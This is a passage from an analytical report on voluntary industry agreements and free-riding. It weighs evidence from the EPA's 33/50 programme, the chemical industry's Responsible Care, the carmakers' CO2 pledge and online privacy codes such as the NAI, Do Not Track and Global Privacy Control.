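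The estimated effect depended heavily on which plants were counted as participants. Across 12,463 plants, Bi and Madhu Khanna estimated that participating lowered a plant's annual releases to about 30 percent below what they would otherwise have been. When they counted every plant of a participating company as a participant, the estimate fell to about 6 percent. With the two ozone-depleting chemicals analysed separately, the effect for the other 15 was of similar size, so the Montreal Protocol cannot explain all of it. The published version, *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012), also reports a weaker effect in company-level data.

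Plant-level data don't remove the selection problem, though, because a company may commit the plants it already intends to modernise. Bi and Khanna tried to correct for this by using information that should predict participation but be unrelated to the plant's later plans, such as whether the EPA had invited its parent company in the first two rounds. But the EPA invited the biggest polluters first, and these companies may have had other reasons to cut their releases.

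Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, found no effect at plant level either. They compared 126 committed plants with 1,908 others that belonged to the same group of participating companies. They reasoned that a company's good publicity benefits all its plants equally, so an individual plant gains nothing extra by committing. This comparison misses any effect the programme had on a whole company. If head office joined and then told every plant to cut its releases, committed plants would look no better than the rest.

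Their figures also show how much the choice of sample matters, even before any statistical correction:

| Comparison | Fall in releases among participants, 1991–95 | Fall among non-participants, 1991–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies listed on the stock market | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| All companies in the EPA's records | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| Plants of listed participating companies | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| Plants of all participating companies | 52.3% | 39.5% |

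Among listed companies, those that stayed out did slightly better than those that joined, perhaps because listed companies were under pressure to clean up whether they joined or not. Participants did clearly better only when the comparison included private companies, many of which were probably smaller and less well known.

The raw figures also cast doubt on the larger estimates. If participation had lowered releases by an extra 30 percent every year, a typical participating plant would have ended 1995 with releases about 75 percent below those of a similar plant outside the programme. In the last row of the table, participating plants' releases ended only about 21 percent below those of other plants, relative to where each group started. The two figures needn't match, because large plants dominate the table's totals while Bi and Khanna's method gives every plant equal weight. But the size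 of the gap suggests that the programme's true effect was considerably smaller than their estimate.

Some evidence suggests that participants changed how they worked. *Inducing pollution prevention adoption*, another plant-level analysis of the programme, found that participants were 38 percent more likely than non-participants to adopt practices that prevent pollution at its source. These practices can include replacing a toxic chemical or redesigning a process, and they are harder to fake or reverse than a pledge.

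### Companies that joined 33/50 in the first year

Bi and Khanna's 2008 draft also divided participants by when they joined. Plants that joined in 1991 reduced their releases significantly faster than other plants (estimate −0.882, standard error 0.330). Plants that joined later did no better than plants that stayed out (estimate +0.184, standard error 0.144). The same pattern appeared for the ozone-depleting chemicals, though with weaker evidence, and for the other 15.

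This result closely resembles the one for the Climate Challenge, but it comes from a different industry and far more data. The size of the estimate is again a problem. Taken literally, it would mean that joining in 1991 cut a plant's releases by 59 percent every year, relative to what they would otherwise have been, leaving almost nothing by 1995.

When a company joined also depended partly on when the EPA invited it. The EPA wrote to the 600 largest polluters in March 1991, to more than 5,000 other companies that summer, and to the rest over the next three years. Of the first 600, 328 joined, compared with 819 of those invited that summer. A company invited in 1993 could hardly have joined early. The largest polluters, which were invited first, might also have improved more than other companies even without the programme.

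Researchers have the same difficulty with the climate targets companies set today. Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026) built a database of targets that large US companies published between 2000 and 2024. They stress how hard it is to separate voluntary cuts from those that carbon prices, subsidies and regulations would have produced anyway.

In both programmes, early signatories were more likely to improve than firms that signed later, and the same pattern appears among AI developers. Signing early can therefore help predict improvement even when it doesn't cause it, and a regulator with few inspectors could reasonably look at the late joiners first. Finding out whether signing early changes a firm's conduct would require a different study design. If the EPA had sent its invitations in random order, researchers could have compared similar companies invited in different years.

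## How does free-riding show up, and what reduces it?

Free-riding on a voluntary agreement takes at least five forms, which leave different traces in the data.

| Form | What the firm does | What appears in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Staying out | Lets other firms pay for a benefit it shares | Signatories improve and the firm does not |
| Signing without acting | Takes the credit and carries on as before | Signatories improve no faster than other firms |
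| Doing only the easy parts | Takes the steps that save it money and skips the rest | Progress on cheap promises, little on costly ones |
| Hiding behind a collective target | Relies on competitors to bring down the industry average | The industry misses its target, and individual results vary widely or stay secret |
| Leaving when the cost comes due | Withdraws before an audit, a deadline or a law | Departures cluster just before the date |

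None of these patterns proves free-riding by itself. For example, a firm may stay out because it already meets the agreement's terms. Leaving is at least public, as when X quit the EU's disinformation code in 2023, a few months before related legal duties applied to it. The most closely studied case of firms signing without acting is the American chemical industry.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so no company could repair its reputation alone.

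At the end of the 1980s the chemical industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not say how much pollution a member could emit. They required companies to keep reducing waste, which a company could do by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but never did.

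King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with the rest of the industry, using the toxic releases that plants must report by law. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and scored each plant against others of similar size in the same line of business.

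Large, well-known companies were more likely to belong, which makes sense because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to belong. Membership could protect them after an accident, because they could claim to have followed accepted practice.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year on King and Lenox's pollution score (standard error 0.014). When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. This second test is weak because it relies only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. The study gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care sped up its members' progress, and weaker reason to think that it slowed them down.

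After 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among firms outside the programme, but by only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest this may be because the programme drew public attention to the companies that had not joined.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), a later study with more years of data, reached a harsher conclusion. It examined 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected for differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline.

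The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents, or roughly 15 percent on the same base. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, though both estimates show a reduction.

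One plausible explanation is that members did the parts that benefited them. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. Accidents had also caused the industry's crisis.

### Sustainable Slopes

The US National Ski Areas Association launched its Sustainable Slopes programme in 2000 with support from federal agencies. According to High Country News' *Ski areas green image not backed by action*, 177 resorts belonged to it. The programme had no specific performance standards, outside checks or penalties.

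Rivera and De Leon (2004), in *Is Greener Whiter?*, studied the first years of the ski industry's voluntary environmental programme in the western United States. Participants were more likely than other resorts to score poorly on a scorecard graded by conservation groups. In a passage quoted in Grist's *New Report Blasts Ski Industry's Voluntary Environmental Program*, Rivera and De Leon accuse participants of "free-riding behavior" because the resorts seemed to expect a greener reputation without earning it. They also criticised the federal agencies for lending the programme credibility.

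The scorecard is a questionable measure of free-riding, though. In a later edition covering 76 resorts, 70 percent of each grade depended on how much the resort had expanded in the previous five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ski resorts barely make eco grade*. The industry objected that this punished growth. The weighting also complicates the comparison. When the programme began, new land-use plans for the western national forests threatened to restrict expansion, so a resort that hoped to expand had a reason to join. Such a resort was also likely to get a low grade, even if it ran its existing slopes well.

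A follow-up by Rivera, De Leon and Koerber, *Is Greener Whiter Yet?* (2006), covered the programme's first five years. Participants no longer looked worse than other resorts. They did not look better overall, but they scored higher on conserving natural resources. Saving energy and water also lowers a resort's bills, so this looks like another case of firms doing the easy parts.

### The carmakers' collective target

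In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association promised the European Commission that the average new car sold in the EU would emit 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2008, about 25 percent below the 1995 level. The Japanese and Korean associations made the same promise for 2009. Each promise covered the average across an association's members, and no manufacturer had a target of its own.

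The average new car emitted 186 grams in 1995 and 163 grams in 2004, according to the European Parliament's summary of the Commission's review. The industry had made half of the required cut in nine of the thirteen years. The average was 158 grams in 2007, so meeting the 140-gram target in 2008 would have required a fall of 18 grams in one year. The average had been falling by just over 2 grams a year.

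Most of the reduction came from better technology, but cars also became significantly bigger and more powerful over the same period. A manufacturer that sold heavier cars made the industry's target harder to reach and faced no penalty for it.

Each firm had little reason to act alone. If a manufacturer with 5 percent of the market cut its own average by 20 grams, at great expense, the industry average would fall by only 1 gram. The manufacturer would bear the whole cost, but all its competitors would also benefit from any delay in regulation, as in the ten-firm game described earlier.

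Outsiders couldn't easily tell who was falling behind, because the industry refused to publish each manufacturer's figures. The environmental group Transport & Environment began publishing its own figures in 2006. *So big cars can be more fuel-efficient too!* summarises the group's third report, which found that BMW's average car used 7.3 percent less fuel in 2007 than the year before, while the industry as a whole improved by 1.7 percent. This suggests that some manufacturers could have moved much faster, though one good year at one company doesn't prove that everyone could have met the target.

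The carmakers had the clear target that Dawson and Segerson's model requires, but they had reason to doubt that missing it would bring a penalty. In a European Parliament debate in October 2007, Chris Davies, who was leading the parliament's work on the issue, complained that there was still no law some five years after the industry's failure first became evident, and said members wanted the carmakers punished for breaking their commitment. But no individual company had made a promise that anyone could hold it to.

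The industry also resisted legislation. IEMA's *Carmakers reject EU plan for CO2 emissions law* (2006) reported that by November 2006 the Commission had said the voluntary commitments were not delivering what it expected, and that carmakers rejected its plan to legislate. In February 2007 the Commission proposed a binding limit of 130 grams by 2012. The EU's original goal was 120 grams, which had already been postponed twice, according to Transport & Environment (2007).

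The EU adopted binding CO2 limits for new cars in 2009. Each manufacturer received its own target, adjusted for the average weight of its cars, and had to pay a penalty for every gram over it. The official average fell to about 120 grams per kilometre by 2015, but part of that improvement appeared only in laboratory tests, because the gap between test results and emissions on the road widened over those years. Individual targets with penalties reduced the incentive to rely on other manufacturers' cuts, but they increased the incentive to do well on the test.

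### Does outside certification help?

An obvious remedy for firms signing without acting is to check what they do. Responsible Care is a useful test because it ran for more than a decade without independent checks and then made them compulsory.

The programme's early record on openness was poor. It required plants to make their environmental and safety policies public, and in 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, telephoned 192 participating plants with nine questions about those policies. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58 percent responded and only 17 percent of those answered every question, or about one plant in ten overall. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by other companies in the industry, but when the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing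 and able to provide the required information.

From 2005 every member had to hire an accredited outside auditor, complete its first audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certification every three years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) applied a similar method to 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents.

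In an earlier, more optimistic paper, the same researchers (Li and colleagues, 2014) argued that certification helps where a programme is failing, as with pollution, and adds little where it already works, as with safety. For the claim about pollution, they relied on an early version of the emissions study as evidence that members' pollution had fallen after certification, but the published version doesn't support that claim.

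The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain in a draft of the emissions study that certification requires a company to have processes for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress. It doesn't set a level of emissions, so a company with modest goals and good paperwork could pass.

Certification also came late, when the law already required non-members to do much of what members had promised. Laws and regulations covered 13 percent of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002, which left less for certification to add. Li and colleagues found no significant safety advantage for members between 1995 and 2010, and suggest that the rest of the industry may have caught up.

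Certification audits might work by driving out weak members instead of improving them, and these studies could also miss that effect. Vidovic and colleagues designed their sample to limit distortions from plants that joined or left around the time of the change. This is sensible for measuring the effect on plants that stayed, but it reveals little about those that left.

The evidence is better for ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that also uses outside auditors. Vidovic and colleagues' draft cites two careful studies in which certified plants cut their pollution more than others, though another study found no link between certification and lower emissions. Plants volunteer for ISO 14001 certification, whereas Responsible Care required all its members to be certified, so the better results may partly reflect the kinds of plants that apply.

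Customer pressure after the audit probably matters too. In *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2005) studied firms in China that already held ISO certificates. They found that the firms chose how fully to comply, depending partly on whether their customers monitored them and what penalties they expected from those customers. A certificate may therefore be weak evidence of compliance if nobody important to the firm checks its practices.

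### Inspectors and penalties

A trade association has difficulty punishing its own members because their executives run it and competition law often limits the penalties it can impose. King and Lenox therefore argue that an agreement may need sanctions from outsiders who know enough to judge each firm.

Their main example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear plant operators police one another's safety. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Twice, it gave its assessment of a plant to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission then inspected the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. However, there were far fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies, and regulation had reduced competition among the nuclear operators. It is hard to know how much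 of the institute's success would survive in a more competitive industry.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines American industrial plants that were subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised the EPA that they would police themselves. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to keep it.

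Short and Toffel also found that plants were more likely to keep promises made without an explicit threat of sanctions. This suggests that stronger threats don't always produce better conduct. A plant that promises under direct pressure may want only to satisfy the regulator, while one that volunteers may already intend to improve. Regulators may also threaten the plants they trust least, although the study took past compliance into account.

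The two findings are compatible because routinely inspecting a whole industry is different from threatening one firm until it signs. But the inspectors in this study were enforcing an existing law, and a regulator waiting for its enforcement date may not have similar power. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement.

Andrew King later drew a similar lesson in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business). According to King, the more effective programmes are backed by pressure from campaigners or government, and they have impartial checks on compliance and a forum where members can revise the rules.

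Reviews of many voluntary programmes give little reason to expect large effects. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003) found that most programmes seemed to meet their targets, but few achieved much that would not have happened anyway. Morgenstern and Pizer's *Reality Check* (2007), a collection of case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan, found modest gains, typically around 5 percent. Gains of that size may justify a cheap programme but are a poor substitute for a law meant to change an industry.

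### The case for tolerating weak members

Strict rules might leave an agreement with only the firms that least need it. One company's accident can bring regulation on a whole industry, so other firms have good reason to want the worst performers in the agreement, where members can at least pressure them. Lagging members also have the most to learn. The chemical association held thousands of meetings a year where companies could compare methods, and it told members in its codes to train their suppliers and customers where necessary.

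There is some evidence that broad membership protected the industry. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to others after Bhopal, but that this harm decreased once Responsible Care existed. In an industry worried about its collective reputation, this benefit could keep companies committed to an agreement even when some members do little.

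The benefit to the public is less obvious, because companies that suffer less from a careless competitor's accidents have less reason to press it to improve. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's finding on accidents may partly justify the reassurance, but members' pollution record does not.

The argument about learning also has mixed support. King and Lenox cite a study of 16 plants in which Responsible Care had the most influence on firms that already had some environmental programme, and information flowed more easily among these firms. The laggards seem to have learned less, although they had the most to learn.

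An agreement could publish each member's results without expelling the weak members. King and Lenox argue that membership works as a "smoke screen" only while outsiders can't judge individual firms. Publication would remove much of that protection, although some firms might then leave. Publication also depends on a measure that firms can't easily manipulate. The chemical industry was unusual because the law required it to report its toxic releases.

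## What did privacy codes written to hold off legislation achieve?

In the late 1990s the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gave websites a chance to protect their visitors' privacy voluntarily, warning that it might ask Congress for a general privacy law if they failed. Companies responded by writing codes, and researchers repeatedly checked what the companies did under those codes. Most large websites soon posted some kind of privacy notice, but far fewer gave people much control over their data. Advertisers resisted most strongly when a way of opting out looked likely to become popular.

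### Privacy notices, 1998 to 2000

In March 1998, FTC staff visited more than 1,400 websites. In the sample meant to represent all US commercial sites, 92 percent collected personal information, but only 14 percent disclosed anything about what they did with it and about 2 percent had a comprehensive privacy policy. The FTC asked for a law to protect children's data, which Congress passed that year. It gave other websites more time to regulate themselves, and extended that time in 1999 after Mary Culnan of Georgetown University found that disclosures had become much more common.

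The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) reports a more demanding survey, which compared sites' disclosures with four principles. Notice means telling people what data a site collects and how the site uses it. Choice means letting people refuse further uses, such as marketing. Access means letting them see and correct their data, and security means protecting it.

| Share of websites | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
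|---|---|---|---|
| Any privacy disclosure, random sample | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| Any privacy disclosure, busiest sites | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| All four principles, random sample | – | 10% | 20% |
| All four principles, busiest sites | – | – | 42% |

The rise from 14 to 66 percent overstates how much disclosure spread, because the 1998 sample covered all commercial sites and the later samples covered only sites with heavy traffic. The busiest sites are a fairer comparison, and 71 percent of them already had a disclosure in 1998.

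The FTC scored sites generously. A site that posted only "This is a secure order form" counted as having a privacy disclosure, and one that let people update an email address could get credit for access. Staff did not check whether sites kept their promises. Even so, only 41 percent of sites in the random sample met the standards for both notice and choice. Disclosure was especially poor for tracking by outside companies. On 57 percent of sites, other companies, mostly advertising networks, tried to place cookies, small files that can identify a visitor from one site to the next. Only 22 percent of those sites disclosed this.

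The law may have encouraged vague policies. The FTC could act against a company that broke its own stated policy, but it couldn't require most companies to have one, so a precise promise was legally riskier than a vague one. One site told visitors who wanted no more email that it would "do our best to honor your request". In a statement on *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000), Commissioner Thomas Leary warned that a site could mislead people into thinking it protected their privacy well just by mentioning privacy.

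In May 2000 the FTC voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a law requiring consumer websites to follow all four principles. It argued that good practice had not spread beyond the industry's leaders, and that only 8 percent of sites displayed a seal from a programme that would check on them. The *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the FTC's report "embarrassingly flawed" and said the agency had no good reason to abandon self-regulation. The share of sites covering all four principles had doubled in a year, from 10 to 20 percent. At that rate, it would have taken until 2008 for all sites to cover them, and even then only in their written policies.

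Congress never passed the law.

### The advertising networks' code

Advertising networks placed adverts on many websites and tracked people across them, usually without their knowledge. In November 1999, a group of these networks announced the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) at an FTC workshop, and published a code the following July. The code let members track people's browsing unless they opted out, but required members to get consent before linking existing browsing records to a person's identity. The FTC praised the code but still wanted a law, because a code could not bind networks that refused to join or later dropped out.

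Many members of the Network Advertising Initiative dropped out. *The Network Advertising Initiative* (Dixon, 2007), a report for the campaigning group World Privacy Forum, reconstructed its membership from archived web pages. The figures for 2010 and 2011 come from *AdChoices?* (Komanduri, Shay and colleagues, 2011).

| Date | Full members | Associate members, exempt from the code | Regulatory threat |
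|---|---|---|---|
| November 2000 | 12 | 0 | The FTC has just asked for a law |
| November 2002 | 2 | 3 | Congress has not acted |
| November 2006 | 8 | 17 | Congress has still not acted |
| August 2007 | 10 | 0 | The FTC is about to revisit the subject |
| January 2010 | 34 | – | The FTC has criticised existing codes |
| August 2011 | 74 | – | The FTC is considering its next step |

Membership broadly followed the regulatory threat, as the economic models predict, but the industry was also changing. The dot-com crash led many internet companies to close or merge after 2000, and the advertising industry had grown a good deal by 2011. These changes less easily explain why L90 and 24/7 Media went from full members in 2001 to associates in 2002, which kept them connected to the NAI but free of its rules. DoubleClick, one of the best-known networks, remained a full member throughout the period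 Dixon studied.

Dixon concluded that the NAI had probably never included a majority of the industry, but the FTC had estimated that NAI members accounted for more than 90 percent of the industry's revenue in 2000. Both could be right, since Dixon was counting companies and a few large ones dominated the market. By 2007 even the industry saw the low membership as a problem. Alan Chapell, an advertising expert, told a conference that at least 50 companies offered targeting based on people's behaviour and only about ten were full NAI members.

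The opt-out often failed. To stop members from tracking them, people had to install an opt-out cookie from each member. In Dixon's tests, more than half of these cookies failed to install on some common combinations of browser and operating system. The tests were informal, and firewalls and browser settings affected the results, but the NAI acknowledged that people often needed help. Clearing cookies, as roughly 30 percent of users did, also erased the opt-outs. The code did not cover newer tracking methods, such as files stored by the Flash video player.

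The NAI relied on TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, to handle complaints. TRUSTe was also an associate member of the NAI in 2005. In March 2002 it reported 30 complaints about the NAI, all concerning opt-out cookies. It stopped publishing the number of complaints it received in 2003, stopped describing their subjects in 2005, and stopped mentioning the NAI in September 2006. Dixon found no public evidence that TRUSTe had carried out the audits the code required, though it may have done so privately.

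### Auditing the second advertising code

In 2009 the FTC increased the pressure. CDT's *Neither a Retreat Nor an Imprimatur* quotes Jon Leibowitz, then an FTC commissioner, warning that this could be the industry's "last clear chance" to show that self-regulation worked. That July a coalition of trade groups, the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), published a new code. One of its members, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, listed fending off "adverse legislation and regulation" among its core objectives.

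The new code required a notice, often a small icon beside an advert, on any page where companies collected or used data for targeted advertising. Komanduri and colleagues looked for these notices on four pages of each of the 100 most popular US websites. They counted only pages where an NAI member was present and at least one advert seemed unrelated to the page's content. In spring 2011 they found a notice on 35 percent of 164 such pages, and that summer on 50 percent of 155. Perfect compliance might have produced a figure nearer 80 percent, since the industry estimated that about a fifth of adverts were not targeted in this way.

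Most of the improvement came from links at the bottom of the page, where few readers were likely to see them. The number of pages with such a link rose from 12 to 46, while the number with a notice near an advert rose only from 45 to 54. Stanford CIS (2011) considered the rule so lax that a link in a website's privacy policy could satisfy it, so some sites without a visible notice may also have complied.

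The networks did better in their own privacy policies. In February 2011, 55 of the NAI's 66 members described their data collection, how they used the data, how long they kept it and how to opt out. Only two also stated that they followed the DAA's code, although the code required this statement. The Interactive Advertising Bureau had set its members a deadline of 29 August, and ten NAI members changed their policies in the week before it. After the deadline, only 18 of 74 members stated that they followed the code.

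Websites had still longer to comply. BBB National Programs, which ran the industry's enforcement scheme, announced in *Accountability Program Issues First Industry-Wide Compliance Warning* (2013) that it would start enforcing the notice rule against website operators in January 2014, more than four years after the DAA published the code.

Opting out also achieved less than many people probably expected. Of the 69 NAI members that explained what it meant, 27 promised only to stop showing targeted adverts, and three of these said they would continue to collect data. Opting out was also difficult. In *Why Johnny can't opt out* (2012), Leon and colleagues watched 45 people try to use nine privacy tools and found serious usability flaws in all of them. Some of the tools were browser settings or blocking software from outside the advertising industry, so the problem wasn't limited to the industry's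 own tools.

Many people did not understand the icon's label either. In another study, reported by Marketing Dive, 45 percent of participants who saw the word "AdChoices" thought it was meant to sell advertising space, and only 27 percent thought it offered a way to stop tailored ads. Very few people used the opt-out. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, which examined transactions on an advertising exchange, found that only 0.23 percent of American ad impressions came from users who had opted out.

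### Why a privacy seal could be a bad sign

A seal is supposed to help people tell good websites from bad ones. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman tested whether TRUSTe's seal did this, using a list of more than 500,000 popular sites and ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that checked websites for problems such as spam and unwanted software. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4 percent of TRUSTe's certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the others. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and, roughly, its type. Edelman disclosed being on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

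In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman blames adverse selection, meaning that a certificate attracts the applicants who deserve it least. A well-known shop gains little from a certificate because its customers already trust it. A dubious site gains more, and can get one just as easily if the certifier barely checks.

Suppose 2,500 of 100,000 websites are untrustworthy. If 1 percent of the trustworthy sites and 2.2 percent of the untrustworthy ones obtain a seal, 975 trustworthy and 55 untrustworthy sites will have one. Untrustworthy sites then make up 5.3 percent of those with a seal, which is close to Edelman's figure. The certifier would have to turn away more than half of the 55 to bring that share below the 2.5 percent found among all sites. Edelman contrasts TRUSTe with BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements.

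TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, responding that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. This is some evidence that the seal affected conduct, but a rejection rate is weak evidence unless the certifier rejects the right applicants.

Seals had looked more useful in the FTC's survey. In its random sample, 52 percent of the 27 sites with a seal addressed all four privacy principles, compared with 20 percent of all sites that collected personal data. The two results are compatible because the FTC scored what sites promised, while SiteAdvisor tested some of what they did. A site with an excellent privacy policy can still send spam. But SiteAdvisor did not test privacy as such, so Edelman's result doesn't show that certified sites broke their privacy policies more often.

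### False claims of membership in Safe Harbor

Some companies claimed credit for following a code they had not joined. American companies could choose to join Safe Harbor, an agreement between the European Commission and the US Department of Commerce that let them receive personal data from the EU if they certified their own compliance with seven privacy principles.

Chris Connolly of the consultancy Galexia reviewed the Safe Harbor scheme in *The US Safe Harbor* (2008). Only 348 organisations passed a basic test of one of the seven principles, and he did not test the other six. Some had privacy policies just two sentences long. Five years later, Connolly told the European Parliament that about one in seven claims of membership was false, according to EUobserver's *Hundreds of US companies make false data protection claims*. Galexia (2013) nevertheless reported some improvement in compliance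 and enforcement since the 2008 review.

The FTC had some power here because it could treat a false claim as deception. In October 2009 it announced settlements with six companies (Hunton Privacy Blog, *FTC Takes Additional Safe Harbor-Related Enforcement Actions*, 2009). These companies had once certified themselves but had let the certification lapse, so carelessness may explain some of the false claims. Twelve more companies settled in 2014 after complaints by Connolly and Galexia, according to PogoWasRight's *FTC Settles with Twelve Companies Falsely Claiming to Comply*.

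It is easy to prove that a certificate has lapsed, but checking a company's data practices takes an investigation. Winston & Strawn notes that in two later cases the FTC did not look at whether the companies were following the principles. This kind of enforcement gives a company a reason to renew its certificate on time but little reason to improve its privacy practices.

### The collapse of Do Not Track

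Do Not Track was meant to be a much simpler way to opt out. A browser would send every website a signal that the user did not want to be tracked, so nobody would have to find an opt-out page or keep a special cookie. But the signal worked only if websites and advertisers chose to honour it. In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, formed a group to agree on what honouring it would involve. By September 2013 every major browser offered the signal, according to MediaPost's *Digital Ad Alliance No Longer Aligned, Pulls Out Of Web Privacy Initiative*.

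The DAA proposed a weaker standard. Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013) explains that it would have limited how companies kept the exact addresses of pages a person visited, but let them continue recording general interests, such as travel. Out-Law News' *Targeted advertising to be subject to 'do not track' standard* reports that people who wanted to avoid targeted adverts would have had to use the DAA's own opt-out. The W3C group rejected the proposal in July 2013.

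Two months later the DAA left the group. Mastria (2013), writing for the DAA, said it had tried in good faith for more than two years and no longer believed the group could produce a "workable" solution. In June 2014 the DAA asked the W3C to abandon the effort (Associations Now, 2014).

Advertisers reasonably objected to browsers that switched the Do Not Track signal on by default, since the signal might then not reflect a user's choice. But they also had a strong financial reason to prefer their own opt-out. Suppose an advert earns half as much when its viewer has opted out. If opted-out users see 0.23 percent of adverts, the industry loses about 0.1 percent of its revenue, but if a browser setting raised that share to 20 percent, the loss would be 10 percent. Perkins Coie reports that the DAA made its proposal in response to the growing use of Do Not Track, which suggests that the signal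 became a problem for advertisers because more people were using it.

### The case for the codes

The NAI argued that its record showed "the effectiveness of self-regulation in providing consumers with notice and choice" (quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *Online behavioral advertising opt-out procedures misleading*). This is partly true. No general US law required websites to post privacy notices or advertising networks to offer an opt-out. By 2011 all 74 NAI members offered an opt-out, although the links to it in two members' privacy policies were broken.

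The codes probably did more to bring about the opt-outs than the notices. Websites had a commercial reason to reassure visitors, since 57 percent of internet users in one survey cited by the FTC had avoided a shopping site because they were unsure how it would use their information. Many sites might therefore have posted notices without a code. Advertising networks had no such reason, because most people did not know they existed. Fewer networks would probably have built opt-outs without a code or the threat of a law.

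The industry could also argue that few people opted out because few objected to targeted advertising. Komanduri and colleagues quote Pablo Chavez, a lawyer at Google, who told the FTC that for every user of the company's advertising settings who opted out, about four edited the interests Google had listed for them and about ten changed nothing. About 7 percent therefore opted out. This partly supports the industry's argument, but 7 percent is about 30 times the 0.23 percent found on the advertising exchange. Although the first figure counts users and the second counts adverts, a gap that large suggests that many people who would have opted out never found the settings.

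### Opt-outs after the state privacy laws

State laws later turned the idea behind Do Not Track into a legal duty. The California Consumer Privacy Act requires businesses to respect a similar browser signal, Global Privacy Control, which tells websites not to sell or share a user's data. George and Dargan's *Global Privacy Control* describes a case over ignored signals in which the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million in 2022. When Consumer Reports published *Many Companies May Be Ignoring Opt-Out Requests Under State Privacy Laws*, 19 states had comprehensive privacy laws.

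Many companies still ignore the Global Privacy Control signal. *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, a study by Hausladen, Wang and colleagues presented in 2025, repeatedly checked 11,708 websites for technical signs that they had recorded a user's opt-out. Reflectiz's *Over Half of Websites Don’t Respect User Privacy* gives the study's compliance rate for April 2024 as 45 percent. That rate is low for a legal requirement, but probably far higher than Do Not Track, which had no law behind it, ever achieved.

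Consumer Reports and researchers at Wesleyan University visited 40 online retailers with the signal on, then looked for those retailers' adverts on other websites. Twelve appeared to be targeting them with adverts anyway. This method could miss a retailer that shared their data without showing them an advert, so the true number may be higher.

An audit published in March 2026 by webXray, a company that analyses online tracking, found 194 advertising services that set tracking cookies despite the opt-out signal, according to TechRadar's *Stop selling or sharing my personal information* (2026). Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* notes that webXray sells its tool to lawyers looking for privacy violations, so it benefits from finding them. A cookie also doesn't prove that a company sold or shared anyone's data. But the audit also found that consent banners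 certified by Google failed to stop Google's own cookies, which suggests that a website could buy an approved tool and still not honour the opt-out.

Regulators have become more active. California's privacy agency has fined companies millions of dollars for violations that include ignoring the signal, according to The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at industrial scale, survey finds* (2026). Frankfurt Kurnit's *Joint State Action Raises Stakes for Global Privacy Control Compliance* describes a joint investigation by three states, none of which still guarantees companies time to correct violations before facing penalties.

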